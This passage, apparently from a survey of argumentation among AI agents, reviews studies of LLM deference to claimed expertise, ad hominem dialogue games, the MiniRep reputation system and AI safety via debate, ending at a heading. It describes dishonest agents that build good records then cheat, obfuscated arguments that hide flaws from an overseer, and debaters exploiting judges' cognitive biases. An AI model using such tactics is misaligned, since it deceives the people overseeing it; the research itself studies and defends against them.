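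The researchers also reduced the effect. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read correct answers in a professional style and in a novice's style, with no titles attached, and calculated the average difference. Subtracting that difference from the model's internal activity as it answered questions brought its accuracy closer to normal when a physician endorsed the wrong answer. The models therefore seem to represent expert style and expert titles in a related way.

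### When an expert disagrees

A model that changes its answer after an expert disagrees may be correcting a mistake or making one. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, a November 2026 study, separate the two. Suppose a model initially answers a share a of yes-or-no questions correctly. It then reverses a share h of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by

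(1 − a)b − ah,

so reconsidering helps only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts at 90% has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini initially answered 91.8% of questions correctly. When an expert disagreed and gave an argument, the model corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers but also abandoned 27.7% of its correct ones. Its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points, because the 5.7-point gain from corrections offset only part of the 25.4-point loss from new mistakes.

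The main experiment tested five older models on 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After the model answered, another assistant gave the opposite answer without reasons. The prompt presented this assistant either as a specialist in the field or just as another assistant. All five models became less accurate when the specialist disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. The table shows how much of the change came from the specialist label, compared with anonymous disagreement.

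| Model | Change in reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 points | −5.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.2 points | −3.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | +5.0 points | −0.9 points (inconclusive) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 points | +0.3 points (inconclusive) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 points | +2.4 points |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then, the disagreement caused the loss, not the label. The number of reversals would have been a poor measure of the harm, because the label caused similar numbers of extra reversals in Llama and Mistral but clearly hurt only Llama.

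The specialist in this experiment was very poor. Because it always contradicted the model, it was right only when the model was wrong. Suppose a real expert is right 95% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right in about 68% of cases, so the model would do better to defer. The losses Tang and Lin measured therefore came from trusting a specialist whose title was unearned. But deferring was less justified for the models than it is for C when C receives an unexplained diagnosis, because the models could reread the excerpt.

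Models responded to descriptions of the source's reliability. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8% of its answers when the source was described as an expert, 1.4% when the expert "may be wrong", and 8.8% when the expert had a good track record. These differences are in the right direction, but the track record, like the expertise, was only an unverified statement in the prompt.

The effect of a message's format can easily be mistaken for an effect of authority. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that agents gave up correct readings of medical images far more often when a false finding came from a radiologist than when it came from a software tool. But only the radiologist's finding was a quotation in prose, and the paper calls the contrast "real but not clean". Tang and Lin avoided this problem in a further test by giving the anonymous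 assistant and the specialist identical arguments. The specialist label still produced 4.4 to 5.6 points more reversals in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Status, model size and newer models

An agent can have high status without claiming any expertise. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous chef. One tried to change the other's mind on a subject related to their work, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt succeeded.

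| Model | Lower-status persuader succeeded | Higher-status persuader succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% |

Higher status helped in every model, but less in the larger ones. In a separate comparison within model families, the gap fell from 4.7 points in the small Qwen model to 1.8 in the large one, and from 4.1 to 3.3 in the Mistral models. These gaps are small, and human annotators disagreed with GPT-5's verdicts in about a fifth of the conversations they checked.

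Status made slightly less difference as conversations went on. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap in success rate between higher- and lower-status persuaders shrank from 5.9 points at turn 5 to 5.1 at turn 15. Telling GPT-5 not to show the effect reduced the gap to 0.2 points, but only because it then resisted almost everyone. Higher-status persuaders succeeded 1.8% of the time and lower-status ones 1.6%. That much resistance would make an agent hard to mislead, but it would be equally hard to correct when it was wrong.

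All these models are now old, as are those in the ChatEval and endorsement studies. Tang and Lin provide the best evidence on newer models, because they also tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5. Attributing the same argument to a specialist instead of an anonymous assistant increased reversals in these four models by 1.2 to 2.4 points. None of the increases was significant by itself in the study's stricter test, but their average of 2.0 points is unlikely to be chance. The label therefore seems to matter less than it did in the older models, although the researchers tested the two groups separately.

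The newer models responded very differently to disagreement that came without an argument. GPT-5.6 Terra reversed its answer 6.8 points more often when a specialist disagreed than when an anonymous assistant did, much like GPT-4o-mini, and the specialist's disagreement lowered Terra's accuracy by 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever reversed its answer, and it was the only model selective enough about reversing to avoid losing accuracy.

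A model that can check a claim may still check it with bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) tested AI judges that could use tools to inspect another agent's work, and gave each judge a false verdict from an earlier screening. When the verdict appeared to come from an authority, every judge tested abandoned correct judgements, more readily if the verdict was that the agent had failed. The judges often gathered the right evidence and then steered their investigation toward the verdict they had been given. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it.

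## Attacks on an agent's character and record

If the quality of a source can give C a reason to believe a claim, it can also give C a reason to doubt one. An *ad hominem* argument attacks an arguer as a reason to reject what the arguer says. *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* (Aikin, 2025) treats it as an appeal to authority in reverse. An authority should be competent, sincere and fair, so evidence that a speaker lacks one of these qualities is a reason to give the speaker's word less weight, but not a reason to think the claim is false.

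"Ad hominem" also has an older meaning. According to ICAR's dictionary entry *Ad hominem*, John Locke used it for pressing people with the consequences of their own principles. Agents with commitment stores do this legitimately whenever they build an argument from what the other agent has asserted.

### Four forms of attack

An attack can be fair or evasive depending on whether its target has offered only its word or an argument that others can check.

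| Form | Example | If the target offered only its word | If the target offered a checkable argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (bad character or ability) | C says that P invented a sensor reading last week | Legitimate if true, because it concerns P's honesty | Evades the argument |
| Circumstantial (inconsistency) | C says that P calls this type of disk unsafe but stores its own data on one | A fair question, because P may not believe its own claim | Evades the argument |
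| Bias | C says that P's owner sells disks | Legitimate, and a reason to find a second source | Evades the argument, but gives C a reason to look for facts P left out |
| Tu quoque ("you too") | C accuses P of inventing readings, and P replies that C invents log entries | Relevant to whether C's accusation deserves belief, but does not clear P | Evades the evidence C has produced |

Writers use these labels differently. Aikin, for example, calls a conflict of interest "circumstantial" and puts inconsistency under tu quoque. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that doubting a statement that rests only on the speaker's word is a response to a statement, not to an argument. On that view, the legitimate cases in the third column are not replies to arguments.

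### Character attacks as moves in a game

Walton's basic scheme for an ad hominem is "X is a bad person, so X's argument should not be accepted". Budzynska and Witek (2014), in *Non-Inferential Aspects of Ad Hominem and Ad Baculum*, object that this scheme treats the speaker's character only as a premise for attacking what the speaker said. In their example, Bob gives a reason for a claim and Wilma replies, "You know nothing about it!" When Bob asserts something, he presupposes that he knows something about the subject. Hearers usually grant this without comment, but Wilma refuses to, and so directly attacks Bob's standing to make the assertion. If she had just walked into the room and remarked that Bob was not very smart, it would not have been an ad hominem, because she would not have been responding to anything he had said.

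A similar view underlies AdHD (Ad Hominem Dialogue), a game that Katarzyna Budzynska and Chris Reed published in 2012. Its protocol makes personal attacks legal moves and defines the legal replies. If P asserts that the sensor is sound and C responds that P invents readings, P can deny the charge or make a similar charge against C. An agent can use Walton's critical questions to defend against an attack, such as whether the accusation is true and whether it bears on the claim. As Gajewska and colleagues note, AdHD defines which replies are allowed but not how well each restores the speaker's credibility.

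Their own game, from 2026, settles outcomes with the credibility switch described earlier, so an argument is acceptable only if its logic stands and its speaker is credible. Every speaker starts out credible, and a successful attack on character switches that credibility off. Gajewska and colleagues illustrate rebuttals and counterattacks with the 2016 debate in which Donald Trump said that Hillary Clinton lacked the stamina to be president. In all, the game allows the target three kinds of reply:

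- A *rebuttal* gives evidence against the accusation. Clinton can cite how much she travelled in office.
- An *undercutter*, here in Pollock's sense, attacks the step from the accusation to its conclusion. She could argue that a president does not need that kind of stamina.
- An *ethotic counterattack* targets the accuser's character. She can call Trump a corrupt liar.

The counterattack works in this game because it removes Trump's credibility, which defeats his argument about her stamina without establishing whether she has it.

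The result also depends on which attack takes effect first. If Trump's does, Clinton is no longer credible, so her reply fails however good her evidence is. If Clinton's counterattack does, Trump's attack fails. The acceptance formula doesn't specify the order, so a designer would need to add a rule, such as leaving the accused agent's credibility unchanged until it has replied.

### A proof from a known liar

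Suppose P, a known liar, sends C a proof that 8,051 is not prime: 83 × 97 = 8,051. The rule multiplies the value of the logic, 1, by P's credibility, 0, so C has to reject the proof. If an honest agent sent the same proof, C would have to accept it. The arithmetic in the proof is correct whoever sends it, so the rule is wrong here. It makes C discard a proof that C could confirm almost instantly, though it does not make C believe that 8,051 is prime. Aikin makes the general point that attacking the speaker cannot make a valid syllogism invalid, and praising the speaker cannot improve it.

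P's record would matter more if the proof were 200 pages long. C might reasonably refuse to read it, or suspect that the technical language hid a gap. A better rule would apply the credibility test only to the premises and steps that C has not checked. C would then accept the factorisation from anybody. The original rule does less harm in election debates, where voters cannot check much of what candidates say about their own intentions.

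### How candidates and language models reply

Gajewska and colleagues used their three categories to compare people with language models. They took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016 in which a candidate replied to an attack on their character. They then had five models, since replaced by newer ones, respond to the same attacks. In the generic condition, they described the model in the prompt simply as a debater. In the persona condition, they told the model to play the candidate and gave it background from Wikipedia.

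| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Generic: Gemini 2.5 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| Generic: Gemini 3.0 Pro | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Generic: GPT 4.1 mini | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Generic: GPT 5.1 | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Generic: Grok 4.1 | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| **Generic average** | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| **Persona average** | 76% | 7% | 17% |

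On average, generic agents counterattacked about half as often as the candidates and used undercutters twice as often. But the models varied greatly. With a persona, Gemini 3.0 Pro counterattacked in 26% of its replies and Grok 4.1 in 25%. In a sample of this size, chance could explain the difference between these rates and the human rate of 32%. GPT 4.1 mini almost never counterattacked in either condition.

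Giving the models a persona moved their use of undercutters closer to the human pattern and their use of counterattacks slightly closer, but it moved their use of rebuttals further away. The three gaps between the average model and the candidates add up to 34 percentage points both with and without a persona, although Gajewska and colleagues report that a persona moved the models towards the human pattern.

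A human expert, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1 classified the replies, and a majority vote with human oversight settled disagreements. Both models were also among those tested. They agreed reasonably well with the expert (0.62 and 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but classification errors could still affect small differences in the results.

The paper attributes the shortage of counterattacks to safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful language. The experiment does not test this, because it never varies safety training. A proper test would compare versions of one model that differ only in that training. Other explanations are plausible. The candidates had an election to win and probably came with attacks prepared, whereas a generic debater had little reason to damage its opponent and might know nothing bad about it. Safety training also did not prevent every vicious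 reply. When Grok played a candidate accused of embarrassing women, it insulted one of them in reply. Gajewska and colleagues also suggest that models counterattack less because they are poor at judging when an audience will consider a personal attack fair.

Fewer counterattacks are a defect in a simulation of election debates, because the model misrepresents how candidates behave. In an inquiry they are more likely a merit, since accusing C of inventing log entries does not show that P's sensor readings are genuine. A counterattack is relevant if the original accusation rests only on the accuser's word, but the study did not record how often that was so, whether the accusations were true, or which replies persuaded anyone.

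Personal attacks can also do harm beyond the exchange. Aikin cites an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, and some saw hostile comments attached to it. Readers who already had a view became more extreme if they saw the comments. So when people are watching a debate between agents, the agents have reason to answer an accusation with evidence where they can.

### Judging an argument partly by its arguer

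*In Defence of Virtue* (Aberdein, 2014) argues that an arguer's character can be a reason to doubt their argument as well as their testimony. The paper replies to Tracy Bowell and Justine Kingsbury, who hold that facts about people can justify doubting their claims but not rejecting their arguments. The example of the proof from a liar also suggests that character should count only against testimony.

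Aberdein agrees that character cannot make a valid logical form invalid. But a hearer has to work out an argument's form from the sentences people use. In 2013, a Twitter account in the name of a British Labour politician announced that 18 of the 29 cabinet ministers were millionaires and would get a £42,000 tax cut. The argument seems valid if "millionaire" has one meaning throughout. But the ministers owned at least a million pounds, while the tax cut was for people who earned at least a million a year, whom Labour had also started calling millionaires. A reader who knows about Labour's usage and sees who is speaking is more likely to notice the switch.

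P could do the same with the word "sound". It might call the sensor sound for passing a factory test, then apply the rule that a sound sensor's alarm means a faulty disk, although that rule requires the sensor to be working now. If P has done this before, C has good reason to check for it again.

Aberdein considers such attacks legitimate only when they concern *argumentational vices*, such as bias, deception or unwillingness to listen. An arguer's other faults are irrelevant unless they are evidence of one of these. This limit is sensible, but the millionaire example supports a weaker conclusion than his. Knowing the arguer's character helps the reader decide where to look for a flaw, but the argument fails because of the double meaning, whoever made it. If C checks P's use of "sound" and finds only one meaning, P's past tricks are no objection to this argument.

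An arguer's character matters more when the hearer cannot finish checking the argument. In an example from Bowell and Kingsbury, someone argues that Tom probably does not speak fluent German, because he is a New Zealander and only 2% of New Zealanders do. Both premises can be true even if Tom is New Zealand's ambassador to Germany. If the arguer enjoys tricking people, the hearer has a reason to distrust the argument. Bowell and Kingsbury say the distrust applies only to the unstated premise that nothing about Tom makes him unusual. Aberdein replies that finding and judging unstated premises is part of judging an argument. The disagreement makes little practical difference to C, which should ask what P left out in either case.

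### Reputation as a standing judgement

An agent that attacks another in the middle of a dispute usually wants to win that dispute. A reputation system instead keeps a record of every agent and applies the same rule to all of them. Agents lose trust when others detect their deceit, but a clever agent can be honest until its reputation is high and only then cheat. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, therefore combine each agent's record with a fresh judgement of its current answer. Their system is for groups of language models that all answer the same question, and it works as follows:

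1. Each agent submits an answer, with or without an explanation.
2. The system estimates each answer's quality, *q*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines the answer's support among the agents with the opinion of a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. Copies of one model count as a single source of support.
3. Another program looks for signs of an attack, such as a false claim that everybody agrees. The system can block up to three of ten answers as suspicious.
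4. The system takes each agent's weight from earlier tasks and multiplies it by e^(3(*q* − *m*) − 8*r*), where *m* is the median quality and *r* is a risk score from 0 to 1. A blocked answer has a risk score of at least 0.9, and the system then cuts its weight by a further 99%.
5. The system caps the total weight of copies of the same model.
6. It selects seven of the ten agents, from at least three different models if possible, and combines their answers. For mathematics, it takes a weighted vote.
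7. Only after fixing the group's answer does it update the records. An agent's recent quality score falls faster than it rises, and an agent blocked as suspicious carries a heavy penalty for at least three more tasks. A run of good answers gradually clears its record.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, seven honest agents correctly give the centre of a circle as (3, −1), and three dishonest ones with excellent records answer (3, 1). Suppose each dishonest agent has a past weight of 1 and each honest one 0.4. If only the record counted, the wrong answer would win by 3 to 2.8. But suppose the system also rates the correct answer at 0.8 and the wrong one at 0.4. The median rating is 0.8, so the honest agents keep their weight of 0.4, while each dishonest agent's weight falls to e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30, even with a risk score of zero. Leaving aside the rules about copies, the honest agents then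 take all seven places.

The researchers tested the system on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and identifying emotions in text, with three dishonest agents out of ten. For each subject, they tried 112 combinations of attack, models and choice of dishonest agents, and compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including a simple majority vote.

| Task | Majority vote, without and with attacks | Best rival, with attacks | MiniRep, without and with attacks |
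|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.3% → 43.8% | 54.4% | 66.8% → 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% → 51.8% | 77.9% | 77.8% → 78.2% |
| Emotions, every label right | 18.5% → 10.7% | 19.6% | 21.8% → 21.2% |
| Emotions, with partial credit | 36.4% → 27.9% | 34.9% | 34.4% → 33.9% |

MiniRep had a large advantage over the best rival only in mathematics. That rival, Beta Reputation, keeps a running tally of good and bad results and lost less than one point under attack. MiniRep lost 4.8 points but started much higher, so its lead comes largely from choosing better answers even when every agent is honest. MiniRep also used the small model's assessment of the current answers before deciding, while its rivals could use that assessment only on later tasks. The comparison therefore does not show how much the agents' records contributed to MiniRep's lead.

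In one type of attack, dishonest agents built up good records by behaving well for 30 tasks, then began to cheat. On programming tasks, with seven agents based on strong models and three on weak ones, majority voting's score fell from 83% to between 45% and 48%. MiniRep scored 81% or 82%, and the best rival method scored between 78% and 81%. The dishonest agents' good records did little to help them under MiniRep, but some simpler methods did nearly as well.

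### Poor feedback, false accusations and clones

A buyer can rate an online seller because the buyer knows what that seller delivered. In a debate, observers see the group's final answer but cannot easily tell who was responsible for it. Suppose M raises the objection that leads P and C to the right diagnosis. If the system rewards everyone for the result, P and C gain as much as M. If dishonest agents talk the group into a plausible wrong answer, the apparent consensus can improve everyone's reputation, including their own.

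MiniRep avoids part of this problem by rating each agent's own answer. But M would get no credit for changing the others' minds, and an agent that is right when most others are wrong can lose quality points for lack of support. The experiments also had no rounds of debate in which agents could influence each other's answers, so they provide no direct evidence about reputation among agents that persuade each other.

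False accusations are a serious danger when agents or customers supply the ratings. Beta Reputation, for example, estimates an agent's reliability as

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2),

where g and b are the numbers of good and bad reports. An agent with 18 good reports and no bad ones scores 95%. Ten false complaints would lower that to 63%, even if they all came from one competitor using ten accounts. Zhang and colleagues say that existing registries of agents rarely tie feedback to interactions that anyone can verify. A registry could require evidence with each complaint and let the accused agent reply, much as the dialogue games do.

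MiniRep does not let agents rate each other, but its detector can still flag honest agents by mistake. In mathematics, it flagged about 35% of the dishonest answers and 9% of the others. At those rates, with three dishonest agents out of ten, about two in every five flags would fall on an honest agent. In programming, it flagged 9% and 5%, so more than half of the flags would fall on honest agents. Some of those agents had probably made mistakes rather than attacked, but the penalty would still remove most of their influence for several tasks.

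Copies of one model can distort a score because they look like independent supporters. MiniRep limits the total weight of *m* copies to the largest individual weight among them multiplied by

1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1).

Three equally weighted copies therefore count as 1.11 agents. This count may be too low for copies that answer separately, since they do not always make the same mistakes.

The cap works only if the system knows which agents are copies. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry provides this information and that each agent keeps one identity. If an attacker registers three copies as three different models, the cap no longer applies and the copies can carry the weight of three agents. If registration is free, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

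## Opposed advocates before a judge

A hearer that cannot tell which agent to trust can have two agents with opposite interests argue in front of it. Suppose P still works for the disk seller, while C now works for an insurer that would have to pay for a new disk. A human operator decides whether to replace the disk. Each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the operator may learn the truth from their argument even though neither agent is impartial.

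That hope depends on four premises:

1. If a claim is false, the argument for it has a flaw that someone could point out.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The opponent gains by exposing it.
4. The judge can recognise a real flaw and tell it from an invented one.

Suppose P presents the disk argument and leaves out the reboot. If C has read the log and the operator understands what a reboot does to the sensor, C will mention the reboot and the omission does no harm. But if the log is lost, nobody can show what is wrong with P's argument. If C never read the log, it won't know to object. If one company owns both the seller and the insurer, C may keep quiet. And an operator who knows nothing about sensors may side with the agent that sounds more certain.

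### Evidence from both sides

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties that try to influence a decision maker with verifiable evidence. A decision maker who knows the relevant variables and what each party wants may not need competing parties, because it can draw the right conclusion from one party's silence. Competition does not guarantee that a less sophisticated decision maker will reach the right conclusion, but it can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

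In the earlier example, a disk has a certified grade from 1 to 5, and a naive buyer pays 3 whenever nobody shows the certificate. If only P has the certificate, P hides the low grades and the buyer overpays for them. If a rival who wants the price to be low also has a copy, the rival shows a 1 or a 2, P shows a 4 or a 5, and if both stay silent the grade is 3. The buyer then always pays the right price without thinking about anybody's motives. Gentzkow and Kamenica attribute this result to the condition that, in each possible state of the world, some party wants that state known. Two parties who both wanted a high price, such as the manufacturer and the shop, would still let the buyer pay 3 for a disk of grade 1.

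Here the buyer can see all the evidence anyone wants to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked what a judge should do when there is time to hear only part of the evidence. In the server example, suppose five tests each favour either P ("faulty") or C ("sound"), and the right verdict is the one that most tests favour. P and C know all five results. The operator knows none and can hear only two. Each agent can present only results that favour its own side and cannot fake any. There are 32 possible sets of results, and the operator wants a rule that gives the wrong verdict in as few of them as possible.

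| Procedure | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| P alone speaks, and wins with any two results | 10 |
| P alone speaks, and wins with two results from tests 1, 2 and 3, or with tests 4 and 5 | 4 |
| P and C each present one result at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| P presents one result and C answers with one, under the best rule | 3 |

Under the first rule, P wrongly wins whenever exactly two tests favour it. Dividing the tests into two groups removes most of these errors. If three tests favour P, at least two must be in the same group, so P still wins whenever it should. The best rule of all lets C answer, but only certain answers count:

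| P presents test | C wins only by answering with test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

P wrongly wins if only tests 1 and 2 favour it, because it presents test 1 and C cannot answer with test 2. It also wrongly wins if only tests 3 and 4 favour it. It wrongly loses if tests 1, 3 and 5 favour it, because C can answer each of them.

The rule lets the operator learn something from C's choice of answer. It looks unfair because tests 1 and 3 are equally informative, yet neither is an answer to the other, so whichever comes up first wins. But if C answers test 1 with test 3, it has in effect admitted that test 2 favours P. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein work out, P is then right with a probability of 75%. If C answers with test 2, the probability is only 20%.

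People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine debating which of two television channels is better, against an opponent who has cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. About 69% thought that Wednesday's report would make a better reply than Thursday's, although each report covers just one day. Replying with Thursday's report suggests that Wednesday's favoured the opponent's channel.

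Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that never fails. P lists three tests that supposedly favour it, and C wins if it can show that one of them does not. If P really has three, C cannot win. If P has fewer, any list of three must include a false entry, and C will point to it. The operator sees at most one result. Glazer and Rubinstein set this procedure aside because they wanted to study how arguments counter one another, but it is close to the idea behind debate between AI systems.

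### Two AI systems and a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for them to check. Two systems see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so the two systems are in pure conflict. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

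A debate can be short even when the full justification is enormous, because the opponent chooses which part to examine. Suppose Alice says there are seven prime numbers from 0 to 15, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. At least one of them must therefore be wrong, and Bob points out which one.

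| Alice's disputed claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so a false count of the primes among a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds to expose. If Alice had given the true count, she could have split it truthfully every time, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

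Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE by hearing a debate, provided both debaters play perfectly. By checking a single system's answer, the same judge could settle only questions in NP. The proof places no limit on the debaters' computing power. In a small experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could not fake a pixel, so the evidence the program received was reliable.

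### A flaw that nobody can locate

Bob can expose Alice's false count only because he can count the primes in each half himself. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number N is prime. She argues that N has no prime factor below some number X, and none from X up to the square root of N. Together these two statements would prove her claim. A quick test shows Bob that N is not prime, so he knows that at least one of the statements is false. But he cannot say which one, because the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may take far more computing than either debater has.

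Here Bob can still win by explaining his test. In other cases he may have no such shortcut and can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking steps at random helps little. If one step of a 100-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps has only a 20% chance of finding it. Researchers use the term *obfuscated arguments* for flawed arguments like this, where the opponent would gain by exposing the flaw but cannot find it.

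The 2018 proof sidesteps this problem by assuming unlimited computing power. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) adds that the original proposal did not formally analyse the game. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the game precisely and proves that, under suitable protocols, the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing power is limited. Those protocols avoid obfuscation by giving up the repeated narrowing, but this also loses much of the saving.

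*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If Bob knows that one of 100 steps is wrong but not which, he can give each a 99% chance of being right. If Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, none of these probabilities is a good one for her to challenge.

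An honest prover can rely on the protocol to establish a true claim only if the argument is *stable*, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. Suppose a true conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is then only about 37%, and Alice may be unable to show that any single estimate is far off. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, so the protocol stays safe but may not be useful. The proof also assumes a judge who can settle whatever small claim the debate ends on.

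### Does debate help the judge?

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, is the best-known early success. Its models debated questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also tested tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and found that debate had little or no effect on those tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting the hidden text, not from judges checking arguments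 better. When the judge has the same material, an opponent helps only if it can find flaws that the judge would miss.

Elasky and colleagues tested this directly on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The score below gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

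| Debater and judge | Change in the judge's score, compared with consultancy | Judge checked for itself, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programming | +1.4 points (inconclusive) | 82% → 31% |
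| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2 points (inconclusive) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the last two pairs, two premises failed together. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to expose. The judge also stopped checking once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were evidence. Five pairs are too few to tell which failure mattered more.

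These successes don't quite show that opposed advocates help a judge, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and so acted more like an independent reviewer than an opponent. The back-and-forth also made little difference, since judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assigned two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to argue for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The judges chose between the two statements both before and after the debate.

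| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% (inconclusive) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% (inconclusive) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% (inconclusive) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% |

Accuracy barely changed among people who heard a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected people's beliefs when one-sided advice did not, but the result is modest. With only about 90 judges in the debate group, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

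The AI judges were weak at recognising flaws. Gemma began with a fair idea of the answers but ended at chance, as if both sides had become equally convincing. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, so it seems to have read the arguments as support for that belief. The debater with the true statement had every incentive to expose the false one, but this did not help a judge that could not tell which was true.

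In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to exploit human judges. They had models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, fallacies or an early framing of the case, without changing the facts. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of participants identified which side was using such tactics, and those who did were less likely to agree with it.

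Here, too, the judge failed to separate good arguments from bad, but the experiment put debate at a greater disadvantage than a real exchange would. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the new fallacies. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The 8.6 points therefore measure how far selected fallacies can move people when the opponent doesn't respond to them.

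Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier.

### Training against a judge

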